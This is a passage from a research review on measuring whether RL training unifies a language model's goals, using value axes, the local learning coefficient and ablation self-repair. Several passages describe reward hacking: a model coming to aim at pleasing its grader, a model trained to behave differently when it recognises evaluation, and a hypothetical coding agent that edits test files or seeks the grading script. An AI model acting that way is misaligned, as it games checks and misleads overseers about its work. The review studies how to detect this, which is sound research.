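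In a related problem called absorption, a narrow feature activates in place of a general one in some contexts. The dictionary's grader feature might not activate when a unit test appears, because the unit-test feature already includes the information that something will be graded. The general feature would then seem to cover every context except coding. Grouping features whose directions are nearly parallel and ablating each group together should reduce the effects of both splitting and absorption. Training the crosscoder with several random seeds would show how much the trend depends on how a particular run divides the activations into features.

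The text used to train the dictionary should also include an equal share from each task, because a dictionary trained mostly on code will have many fine distinctions for code and only a few broad features for refunds. Using only text written by the late checkpoint would be a worse mistake. If RL has made its answers more alike across tasks, a few features will be enough to describe them, and the same features will seem to cover many contexts. Half the text should come from early checkpoints and half from late ones, and researchers should check that the trend still appears with a second dictionary trained on the early text alone.

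Researchers can test the whole procedure on models whose structure they already know. They could fine-tune one copy of a small model to have ten unrelated habits and another to serve a single stated aim in ten kinds of task, choosing the habits so that the two copies behave alike in training. If researchers can't tell these copies apart using the counts, a trend in the same counts over an RL run would be weak evidence about the model's goals.

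## Following one evaluative direction across tasks and training

Counting features requires a dictionary, which can distort the count. Researchers can avoid this problem by following one direction that seems to matter in many tasks. The best candidate so far is a direction along which activations rise when a model is doing well and fall when it is doing badly, whether the task is maths, code or a game. If RL created this direction, it might be part of the shared objective that unification predicts, but it could also have existed before RL, in which case finding it in a trained model is no evidence that anything changed.

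### Rewarded and punished moves in a maze of emoji

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained several language models with RL in a maze whose squares held emoji with no pleasant or unpleasant associations. In one version, the model gained 20 points for reaching a ruler, lost 10 for reaching a card index, and lost 0.1 for each step onto a receipt. The model never saw the whole maze. Each prompt gave the model's position and the emoji on the neighbouring squares, and the model answered with N, E, S or W.

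The researchers then averaged the model's activations over paths that ended on the rewarded emoji and subtracted the average over all other paths. They did the same for the punished emoji. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the main model, the two resulting vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.947 at the layer where they were most opposed.

Part of that opposition comes from the subtraction. Suppose the three emoji meant nothing to the model and were equally different from one another, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. If the groups of paths were equal in size, the vectors for any two emoji would be 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5. The measured cosine of −0.947 is well beyond that. Han and colleagues also measured both vectors relative to the neutral paths alone, which removes this bias, and the vectors were still opposed.

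The vectors also affected the model's behaviour outside the maze. Steering with the punishment vector made the model's language more negative, lowered its stated confidence, and made it backtrack and refuse harmless requests more often. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Activations also lay further towards the reward end when the model answered maths and general-knowledge questions correctly.

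Steering had the same effects in models that had never been trained on the maze, including models that had only been pretrained. Han and colleagues conclude that RL recruited an existing direction, which they call the functional welfare axis. Functional welfare is their term for an estimate of how well things are going for the system relative to its goals, and they do not claim that the system feels anything. The effects persisted when they swapped which emoji earned the reward, or changed the model family, model size or RL algorithm. The effects also largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning replaced RL, so the recruitment is not specific to learning from reward.

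Maze training changed what moved the model along this axis. Only the trained models' positions on the axis depended on whether a path ended well or badly in the maze, because the emoji had no value yet for the untrained models.

It is less clear how closely the axis matches pleasant and unpleasant emotion. Anthropic researchers earlier derived directions for 171 emotions from short stories, and these vary mainly along a line from unpleasant to pleasant. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reports a cosine of only 0.12 between that line and the maze axis, while *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) cites an R² of 0.948. The two figures are compatible if the R² measures how well an emotion's position on one axis predicts its position on the other, because two axes can rank emotions almost identically and still differ in most of what they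 represent.

### The value axis in Qwen3-8B

A second group found a similar direction without any RL training. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's turns in the style of Qwen3-8B, so the researchers could control when the player discovered the rule.

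They took the first paragraph after the discovery and split it at the word or mark that satisfied the rule. In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the split comes at the dash, where success becomes certain. The value axis is the average difference between activations after and before that point:

*v* = average over conversations of [ mean(*x* after) − mean(*x* before) ].

They tested the axis on 25 new rules by measuring how well it separated text after the split from text before it. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen token from after the split lies further along the axis than one from before it. Chance is 0.5, and the axis scored above 0.95 at layers 21 and 22. However, the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, so an axis that partly measured position would also score well. Results from other tasks are therefore more convincing.

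One task was a set of 455 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The model's position on the axis dropped just before it wrote a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me recheck". Steering towards high value reduced such backtracking, and steering towards low value increased it. On programming problems, steering towards high value produced shorter solutions with fewer comments.

The axis measures correctness only roughly. When Jiang and colleagues compared correct programs with damaged versions, scrambling the order of the lines lowered the value most. Shortening every variable name to one letter, which leaves a program correct, had a clearer effect than adding bugs, so the axis may partly reflect whether code looks like good code.

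They also tested whether training changes what the model values. Using direct preference optimization, they trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to pick one favourite word from a list. The share of trials in which the favourite ranked highest on the value axis rose from 21 per cent, about chance, to 36.2 per cent. The rate at which the models picked the favourite rose much more, from 27 to 88 per cent. Training can therefore change a model's choices much more than it changes how those choices rank on the value axis.

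The rise appeared only when the favourite word was in the model's own answer. When the word was in the user's prompt, its ranking hardly changed, and steering the activations on the word did not make the model more likely to pick it. Jiang and colleagues infer that the axis tracks the model's confidence in its own course of action rather than how desirable something is.

They also built a second axis from the same conversations by comparing whole paragraphs written before and after the first positive feedback. On this axis, the favourite word rose in both positions, and steering the word in the prompt increased how often an untrained model picked it from 37.7 to 44.1 per cent. This small change in how the axis was built therefore produced something closer to a preference.

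### A signal of progress is not an objective

A model could use one direction to represent how well it is doing at coding, refunds and research while pursuing a different goal in each, so we can't infer from a shared direction whether the model has a single goal. Similarly, a satnav shows the time remaining to whatever address the driver enters, so we can't infer from the display whether the driver always goes to the same place.

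In RL terms, the signal estimates a value *V*(*s*, *g*), which depends on the current situation *s* and the current goal *g*. Unification means that *g* becomes the same in many contexts. A model could have one shared direction for *V* whether it has a single *g*, a separate *g* for each kind of task, or a *g* that it takes from each new prompt.

The distinction matters because a progress signal would pass several of the tests for a shared objective. It is localized, it is active in many tasks, and removing it could affect behaviour in all of them. Counting the contexts that each feature covers could therefore wrongly include it in a unified goal. The check on instructed tasks would not always exclude it either, because a model that loses confidence when the signal is removed may choose differently even if it can still follow instructions.

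Williams raises the related question of whether these directions represent pleasure and displeasure. They might instead represent preferences, judgements of value, or beliefs about whether a desire has been satisfied. Knowing that a desire has been satisfied is different from the thing desired. For unification, the belief interpretation is the most important alternative. A model may represent that it has satisfied its grader simply because the prompt included an instruction to do so, and represent with equal confidence that it has satisfied a user.

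The axis exists before RL, so finding it at a late checkpoint is not evidence of unification. But RL can change which events move the model along the axis, and several of Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that post-training does this.

In the finished Qwen3-8B, prompts asking the model to extract facts from a text made up 33 per cent of the top quarter of prompts by value and none of the bottom quarter. The base model showed no such pattern. Researchers had used synthetic documents to teach another model that a fictional company called Wood Labs runs evaluations, and had trained it to write code differently when evaluated. Mentioning Wood Labs barely changed the value signal before that training, but afterwards the signal was about 0.7 standard deviations higher in prompts that mentioned the company.

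The Wood Labs result resembles the start of reward-seeking, because a sign of evaluation began to raise the model's estimate of success. Jiang and colleagues point out that the result could also mean the model found the evaluation tasks clearer.

### What changed during maze training

In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the maze training on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and extracted the reward and punishment vectors at every saved checkpoint. At the layer where the vectors were most opposed, the cosine between them fell from −0.573 before training to about −0.95 by step 50, then stayed level. The starting figure is close to the −0.5 expected from three unrelated emoji. In a second run with a smaller batch size, the model learned the maze less well and the cosine reached only −0.694.

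An outside replication by davidafrica, in *functional-wellbeing*, found a later change in a larger model. The cosine, averaged over the late layers of Qwen3-14B, was +0.15 at step 100 and −0.86 at step 375. In Llama-3.1-8B, which did not master the maze, the cosine was +0.09 after 400 steps. The opposition therefore seems to develop as a model learns the task, not merely as training steps accumulate.

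Li and colleagues then tested whether the model had come to use such a direction. In a smaller maze, an unavoidable wind carried the model to a good or a bad square, and in half the episodes a message announced the outcome three steps earlier. Both before and after RL, they fitted a direction separating good outcomes from bad ones.

| Measurement | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the explained variation in future reward that the direction added | 3.3% | 37.6% |
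| Moves changed by adding a natural-sized shift along the direction | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Reduction in the announcement's effect when the direction was removed at three layers | 1.8% | 19.3% |

The last two rows show that before RL, steering along the direction changed the model's moves, but the model's normal reaction to an announcement hardly depended on it. After RL, that reaction depended more on the direction, but steering changed fewer moves, probably because the model's choices had become less random. Researchers who only tested steering would have concluded that the direction had become less important.

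The rise from 1.8 to 19.3 per cent is somewhat inflated because the announcement had a smaller effect on the trained model's moves to begin with. The absolute reduction still grew about fivefold. The comparison uses only one training run, and the figure before RL is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

These results are good evidence that RL can make a model depend more on an existing evaluative direction. The maze rewarded a single goal throughout, so the results are not evidence that goals merged.

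### Measuring the direction at each checkpoint

Nobody appears to have followed such a direction through RL on many kinds of task. A study could first estimate the direction in the base model from the hidden-rule conversations and keep that vector, *v*₀, fixed. Researchers would then run the same conversations through each later checkpoint *c* and estimate a new vector, *v*(*c*). They would measure the angle between the two vectors and compare their causal effects and the inputs that activate them.

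The angle shows whether the model still represents progress in the same way. Noise makes any two estimates look less alike than they are, so researchers should estimate each vector twice from separate halves of the conversations. If the halves agree with reliabilities *r*₀ and *r*(*c*), the corrected cosine is

cos(*v*₀, *v*(*c*)) / √(*r*₀*r*(*c*)).

An observed cosine of 0.72 becomes 0.8 when corrected for reliabilities of 0.9. Researchers need both the fixed vector and the new one, as with the grid-world probes.

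To measure each vector's causal effect, researchers should add and remove it in both the free-choice and instructed tasks, and compare the results with those for random vectors of the same size. If removing the vector makes the model hesitate in every task but doesn't change which outcome it chooses, the vector represents progress toward the objective rather than the objective itself.

The range of triggers bears most directly on unification. For each event, researchers would prepare two copies of a transcript that differ only in whether the event happened, and record the change Δ in the signal just afterwards. They could then fit

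Δ = *aS* + *bC*.

*S* is 1 if the event advances the goal stated in the prompt, −1 if it sets that goal back, and 0 if it does neither. *C* is defined the same way for the candidate goal, such as pleasing the grader. Some events must affect only one of the two goals, or the fit cannot separate their effects. In the refund task, where the grader scores only politeness, paying the customer advances only the stated goal, and a warm apology advances only the candidate goal.

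The ratio *b*/*a* shows how much the signal responds to the candidate goal compared with the stated one. It might develop in either of these ways:

| Checkpoint | Code | Refunds | Research summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Late, possibility A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Late, possibility B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Unification predicts possibility A, in which pleasing the grader now counts as success in every task, even when the prompt asks for something else. In possibility B, it counts as success only in coding tasks. If the ratio stayed near zero everywhere, the signal would still track whatever goal the prompt set.

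The transcripts need careful matching because Li and colleagues found that the same outcome produced different readings depending on whether the model had been told about it in advance. A direction fitted on announced outcomes kept only 24 per cent of its above-chance accuracy on unannounced ones before RL, and 40 per cent afterwards, even when the model was told its score in both cases. If the model were told in advance which tests would pass in the coding transcripts, but told nothing in advance in the refund transcripts, that difference alone could look like a difference between goals.

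Researchers should also compare changes in the signal rather than its overall level. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a benchmark, the signal rose on correct answers to new questions from that benchmark, but not on those from a different benchmark. RL on many kinds of task could likewise raise the signal in all of them just by making the model more confident.

Possibility A would still need evidence from the model's choices, because a model can register an event as a success without acting to bring it about. A flat ratio would not rule out unification either. In the experiment with favourite words, training changed most of the models' choices but moved the value axis much less, so a new objective could govern behaviour before it had much effect on this signal.

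## Detecting stages of training with the local learning coefficient

Unlike most of the internal measurements so far, the local learning coefficient (LLC) doesn't require researchers to choose a component, feature or direction to follow. It is a single number that measures the complexity of the solution a network has reached at a checkpoint, based on how the loss (the error that training reduces) changes when the weights move slightly. If a model reorganises during RL, a change in its LLC may reveal this even if researchers don't know what to look for.

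### Why flat regions mean simpler solutions

Large networks have more weights than most solutions need, so some changes to the weights leave the answers unchanged. Suppose that changing the two weights of a toy model by *u* and *v* from their best values raises the loss by (*u* + *v*)². Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount then leaves the loss unchanged, so the best solutions form a flat valley. Mathematicians call any point in this valley degenerate. If the loss rises by *u*² + *v*² instead, every change increases it, and the best solution is a single point at the bottom of a bowl.

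Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models with degenerate solutions, measures this difference with the LLC, written λ. The nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a volume that shrinks roughly as ε^λ when ε gets smaller. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the strip along the valley ten times narrower, so λ is ½. The same change makes the area of the disc at the bottom of the bowl 100 times smaller, so λ is 1. Each independent direction in which the loss rises as a square adds ½, one in which it rises as a fourth power adds ¼, and one in which it stays constant adds nothing.

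A low LLC means that few directions matter, so one can round many of the weights without harm and describe the solution with little information. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights. Models with higher LLC estimates tended to be less compressible, and when the weights were compressed by rounding, the relationship was linear over much of training. This supports the estimates, which cannot be checked directly because nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer.

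### How a complex solution overtakes a simple one

Watanabe's theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every weight setting and updates it as data arrive. After *n* examples, the learner favours the region with the lowest free energy,

*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*,

where *L* is the average loss per example of the solution in that region. The penalty for errors grows in proportion to *n*, while the penalty for complexity grows only with its logarithm. A more accurate but more complex solution can therefore lose at first and win later:

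| Examples (*n*) | *F* of simple solution (*L* = 0.30, λ = 20) | *F* of complex solution (*L* = 0.20, λ = 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 438 | 614 |
| 3,230 | 1,131 | 1,131 |
| 10,000 | 3,184 | 2,553 |

The two solutions have equal *F* when *n*/log *n* equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. Here that ratio is 40/0.1 = 400, which puts the switch at about 3,230 examples. The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on *F*. If we ignore smaller terms in the formula, the odds are more than 100 million to one in favour of the simple solution at 3,000 examples and in favour of the complex one at 3,500.

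Ordinary training moves a single set of weights by gradient steps, and its exact relation to this ideal learner is an open problem. But the theory suggests looking for long plateaus separated by sudden improvements in which the LLC rises. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used plateaus in the LLC to divide the training of a language model with 3 million weights into five stages. The model learned which word pieces follow which, then common longer phrases, and then, over two stages, a circuit for continuing patterns from earlier in the text. The LLC fell during one of those two stages, so even this small model did not become more complex throughout training.

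### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Researchers can't measure volumes directly in a space with a billion dimensions. The usual method, from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), takes a random walk through the weight settings around the checkpoint. Each step combines a push towards lower loss, a pull back towards the checkpoint, and random noise. The estimate is

λ̂ = *n*β × (average loss during the walk − loss at the checkpoint),

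where *n*β sets how strongly the walk favours low loss. Around a degenerate solution, the walk easily finds other settings that work equally well, so the average loss rises little and the estimate is low.

The walk has to stay close enough to the checkpoint to describe the solution there, but far enough away that noise doesn't hide changes in loss. With the wrong settings, it can also find a better solution than the checkpoint, and then the sampler is training the model. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) guards against this by running ten walks and discarding any in which more than 5 per cent of the samples have a lower loss than the starting point.

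### From a corner to the cheese

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to RL in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They replaced loss with regret, the gap between the best achievable average return and the agent's own. If *G* is the regret and *n* the number of episodes, the formula becomes

*F* ≈ *nG* + λ log *n*.

The agent's behaviour changes during training, so its earlier episodes are not a fair sample of what it would do now. The theory corrects for this by weighting each episode by how much more or less likely the current policy is to choose the same actions than the earlier policy was. The proof also assumes that no episode can return more than the best achievable average from its starting point. That holds in a deterministic environment where the network can represent an optimal policy, but it can fail when returns depend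 partly on chance, as in many realistic tasks.

The experiment trained a small network to move a mouse around an 11-by-11 grid until it reached a piece of cheese. Shorter routes earned more. In the main runs, the cheese was often in the top-left corner and otherwise could be anywhere. (The caption of the main figure puts it in the corner in about a third of episodes, while the stated settings imply about 40 per cent.) The agents typically went through three phases:

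| Phase | Behaviour | Mean LLC estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 (6) |
| 2 | Takes a shortest route to the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126 (47) |
| 3 | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 329 (85) |

During training, regret falls in steps while the LLC rises in steps, a pattern that Elliott and colleagues call opposing staircases. The averages come from 25 runs, 23 of which went through all three phases. The researchers chose settings that made two transitions as common as possible, and with some other settings the agents skipped the corner phase.

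The timing also fits the formula. When delay reduces rewards by less, a detour loses less reward, so the better policy has a smaller advantage in regret and training should take longer to switch to it. With the cheese placed as in the main runs, a line fitted to the results puts the switch from phase 1 to phase 2 at about 740 updates when each step of delay reduces the reward by 3 per cent, and at about 990 when the reduction is 2 per cent.

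The LLC estimate appears to do more than mirror regret. The two could be linked, because an agent that already does badly has less return to lose when the sampler disturbs its weights, which could keep its estimate low. Elliott and colleagues showed that the relationship is not linear, but it could still be curved. Phase 3 provides better evidence, because the LLC drifted down in every run although the policy and its regret hardly changed. The overall size of the weights rose steadily throughout training, so it doesn't explain the steps either.

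The absolute values are less reliable than their ordering. Since *n*β was 1,000, an estimate of 329 means that average regret rose by about 0.33 during the walk, on a scale where an episode can return at most 1. The sampler was therefore visiting much worse policies than the one at the checkpoint.

The most interesting result for goal unification comes from estimating the LLC only on grids with the cheese in the corner. Agents in phases 2 and 3 behave equally well there, just as the two office agents earn the same scores in training. Yet the estimate often jumped or changed slope when an agent moved from one phase to the other. The geometry around a solution may therefore change with an agent's objective even on tasks where its behaviour stays the same. These corner-only estimates varied much more, both within and between runs, so the result is worth following up but does not yet provide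 a working test.

### Unification need not look like simplification

When the mouse went from heading for the corner to heading for the cheese, a small case of goal pursuit replacing a heuristic, the LLC more than doubled. This makes sense because a mouse heading for the cheese has to use the cheese's position everywhere, while one heading for the corner can mostly ignore it. A study should therefore not assume that a model becomes simpler as its goals unify.

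However, the comparison with a language model is loose, because the mouse replaced one rule with a better one, whereas unification would merge many habits that already work. Reaching the corner could also be described as a simple goal that training replaced with a more complex one.

Merging many habits might well reduce complexity. Elliott and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a policy of acquiring resources in every environment could be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each, and that training might favour it even if it earned somewhat less reward. The same reasoning applies to a model that replaces separate habits for code, refunds and research with the single aim of pleasing its grader.

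If two solutions perform equally well, only the λ log *n* term separates them, and the ideal learner prefers the simpler one. *Patterning* (2026) calls this internal model selection. The best-known candidate for a change from one such solution to another is grokking, where a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes this to a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorising circuit but slower to learn. Training gradually strengthens the general circuit at the expense of the memorising one. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes grokking as a move between solutions with almost no loss but different LLCs.

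Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer network with two attention heads to sort numbers. At first, the heads handled overlapping ranges. Complexity, as measured by the LLC, then fell as each head took over a separate range, even without weight decay, a common technique for keeping weights small. Similarly, a model's collection of habits could become simpler without becoming unified.

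A rising LLC is just as ambiguous. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt, with the training rules drawn from a fixed set. When the set was moderate in size, the transformers first approached a general method that works for any rule, then switched to a more complex solution specialised to the set.

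| What changed | Complexity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse stopped heading for the corner and headed for the cheese | Rose | More general |
| A regression model specialised to its training rules | Rose | Less general |
| A network grokked a general rule | Fell | More general |
| Two attention heads divided the numbers between them | Fell | More divided |

So the direction in which the LLC changes can't by itself identify unification. If the LLC fell while performance stayed constant, that would suggest consolidation only if performance also held up on unfamiliar tasks. In one of Hoogland and colleagues' experiments, the LLC fell while a regression model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Many of the scaling weights in the model's final layers had dropped to zero, which may explain part of the fall.

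Researchers could also estimate the LLC for each kind of task separately and for all tasks pooled. Suppose coding and refunds each constrain 100 directions in the weights, and the loss rises quadratically along each direction. Each task then has an LLC of 50. The pooled LLC is 100 if the two tasks constrain entirely different directions and 50 if they constrain the same ones. If the pooled LLC fell while the separate ones stayed level, it would mean the tasks had come to rely on more of the same structure. Shared abilities would also lower the pooled LLC, so the fall would be evidence for a shared objective only if it appeared on free-choice tasks and not on instructed ones.

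### The LLC of individual components

One can also estimate the LLC of a single part of a network by letting the sampler change only that part's weights. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) used this method to track the attention heads of a two-layer language model. The heads' LLC curves were similar early in training and diverged as the heads took on different roles. To study goals, one could look for components whose LLC on free-choice tasks changes during RL, then ablate them.

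How well this works in larger models is doubtful. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) compared LLC estimates with ablation effects for all 144 attention heads and MLP blocks of Pythia-1B, at 154 checkpoints. The task was to close nested brackets correctly, and they had already used interventions to identify 26 components that do this. At the final checkpoint, components with higher LLC estimates tended to have larger ablation effects, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

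To track components over training, they used a simpler measure, the average steepness of the loss around each component. Changes in this measure had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the component's ablation effect. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's own ablation effects with the median across all components, so most of the agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model. A study that found one "goal component" changing in step with behaviour would need the same control.

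### The shape of a model's representations

Other developmental measures use activations instead of weights, which makes them far cheaper. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, ran about 10,000 texts through each checkpoint and measured how many dimensions the final activations occupy. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the variation along axis *i*, then

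effective rank = exp( −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ ).

If four axes have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one axis has 97 per cent and the others have 1 per cent each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

In pretraining, OLMo and Pythia models went through three geometric phases while their loss fell steadily. Their effective rank collapsed during the first steps, then grew two- to threefold as the models learned short phrases from their training data, then shrank again as they improved at questions that depend on longer context. In post-training of Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization raised the effective rank, and RL on tasks with checkable answers lowered it.

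A narrower range of answers could explain that last contraction more simply than many habits merging into one objective. In the same run, the model after RL solved more competition maths problems than its predecessor when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256. It had become better at its favoured solutions and less likely to find others. Because the final activations determine the probabilities of the next token, this narrowing could shrink the effective rank without any change in the model's goals. Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

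A low effective rank also doesn't mean that the largest axes hold what matters. Keeping only the ten largest axes in Pythia-1B reduced its accuracy on science questions from 84 to 23 per cent, while removing those ten left it at 85. Changes in behaviour may not show in the weights at all, since *GRRR* (2026) reports that fine-tuning and RL leave the overall spectrum of the weight matrices almost unchanged, even when the resulting models behave differently.

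### Obstacles to using the LLC on large RL runs

The most obvious problem is the amount of compute required. Each estimate in the mouse experiment used five walks of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 episodes per step, or 144 million episodes in all. That was feasible on a tiny grid, but a single estimate with these settings would need about 16 times as many gradient steps as the continued RL run of Olmo 3 7B, which lasted about 1,850 steps. An agentic language model would need a sampler that uses much less compute, or recorded tasks in which the model chooses only the next action.

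The sampler's settings matter as much as the compute it needs. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) found that the right step size differs between models and even between regions of one model's weights. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), settings carried over from one small model to another gave an estimate of 157 with an uncertainty of 57. The estimate for a single inactive unit was negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), existing proofs that such samplers converge rely on assumptions that probably don't hold for neural networks.

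Ji and colleagues found a more basic problem in Pythia-1B. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its usual size and changed the model's predictions. When they kept the sampler close enough to the checkpoint to preserve the predictions, the pull towards the checkpoint, rather than the loss, largely determined the result. They therefore set explicit limits on how far the predictions could change, and calculated much of the geometry without a random walk. They also measured how far each altered model's predictions were from the checkpoint's, which makes the checkpoint an exact minimum. A study of RL should use the same measure, because a checkpoint in the middle of training is rarely at a minimum of its regret.

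There is almost no evidence from large models trained with RL. The Pythia models have no RL stage, and the mouse's network is tiny. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies related tools to reward models, which score outputs rather than act as agents. Barez and colleagues add that in most LLC results, researchers match a transition to a known event after training has finished. Nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition before it happens.

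Even a reliable LLC estimate would only show that something had changed. Hoogland and colleagues found no matching change in structure or behaviour for the last of their language model's five stages, and a jump during agentic RL could equally come from a new objective or from learning to use a search tool. The LLC is therefore most useful for choosing which checkpoints to test. Researchers could estimate it at regular intervals, then run the grader-belief tests and ablations on checkpoints either side of each jump to see whether those measurements change at the same step. They should also test some checkpoints from the plateaus, because goals could change without a visible jump in the LLC.

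## Measuring resistance to ablation, steering and retraining

A jump in the LLC can show that a model has changed, but testing the third prediction, that a unified model is more resistant to intervention, requires disturbing the model and measuring how far it recovers. Ablation, steering and retraining need separate measurements because a model can resist one but not another. In the experiments so far, larger models made up for less of the damage from ablation than smaller ones but were harder to steer.

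### Direct effects, total effects and self-repair

Each attention head and MLP block adds its output to a running total, and the model converts the final total into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A component's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit. Its total effect is the change in that logit when researchers ablate the component and let the rest of the network respond.

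Self-repair is the part of the direct effect that later components restore. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, calculate it as

self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect.

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Ablating the head changes this direct effect by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has restored 60 per cent of the head's contribution.

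In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model while it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally reduce the logit of the model's top answer, also reduced it less. For ablations at middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which other researchers had suggested teaches networks to cope with missing parts.

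Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text in several model families. Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the effect lost. Some of it came from normalisation, a step that divides the running total by its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the total, so the model divides by a smaller number and the other components' contributions grow. On average, this restored around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as only a rough indication. They had first assumed that the repair was intentional, but after finding that rescaling produced some of it, they suspected that more of it was a by-product too.

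Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair is the release of an opposition that was there all along. In four models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict. They then varied the strength λ of that signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). For most of the later units they tested, the contribution *E* to the verdict followed a straight line:

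*E*(λ) = *own* + γλ.

If *own* is 0.5 and γ is −2, the unit opposes the verdict by 1.5 when the signal is normal and supports it by 0.5 when the signal is gone. The unit follows the same rule in both cases, although comparing only those two points might suggest that it had switched on to compensate. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers selected units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response they checked, so its share seems to depend heavily on the task and method.

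### Ablation in models of different sizes

Ablating the same number of heads in two models rarely does the same amount of damage. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) therefore compared six Pythia models at equal damage. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researchers ablated more and more of the heads that retrieve the name "Mary", and compared the models at the point where the lost direct effects added up to 0.5 logits.

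The 410M model recovered all of the loss and ended with a slightly larger preference for "Mary" than before. The 12B model did not recover 0.38 of the 0.5 logits it lost. Much of the difference came from heads that normally lower the correct name's logit. They subtracted about 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model had less suppression to remove to offset the loss.

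The large model still had working backup heads. In a related test that removed about 0.85 logits, preventing selected backup heads from adjusting raised the harm from 0.58 to 0.88, although the net response of all the remaining heads was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing adjustments may partly cancel, but they have not tested this. A study of resistance should therefore measure both the net recovery and the effect of blocking the model's usual adjustments.

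Backups also make goal-relevant components harder to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model, by the effect of ablating each one alone. A known backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the researchers first removed the three main heads and ranked the rest by how much their importance grew, the figure rose to 94%. If a model has a backup route for pleasing its grader, ablating components one at a time will probably miss it and make the computation look more concentrated than it is, so researchers should remove the main component and then search again.

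### Why repairing a word is not defending a goal

All this repair restores the score of a single next token, before the model generates any text. A network with several ways to retrieve a name has redundancy, but redundancy is not evidence that the network is trying to bring about some outcome. GPT-2 and the Pythia models show self-repair even though they were never trained with RL.

Some of the machinery that resists steering is also part of a model's normal operation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5 per cent of the way through pretraining, had appeared by 21 per cent, and then grew stronger. The researchers attribute it to pretraining rather than fine-tuning or RL, and suggest that it helps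 to explain why steering needs such large interventions. A study of RL should measure this resistance at the last checkpoint before RL and subtract it from later measurements.

Evidence that a model protects a goal would have to come from whole tasks. Suppose a coding agent has learned to raise its score by editing test files, and researchers ablate the components it uses to do that. The agent should stop if editing tests was an isolated habit, but if it was a means to a high score, the agent might look for the grading script or copy a stored answer instead. Researchers would therefore need to record whether the agent reaches the same result another way, and next-token logits provide very little evidence of that.

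### Steering and model size

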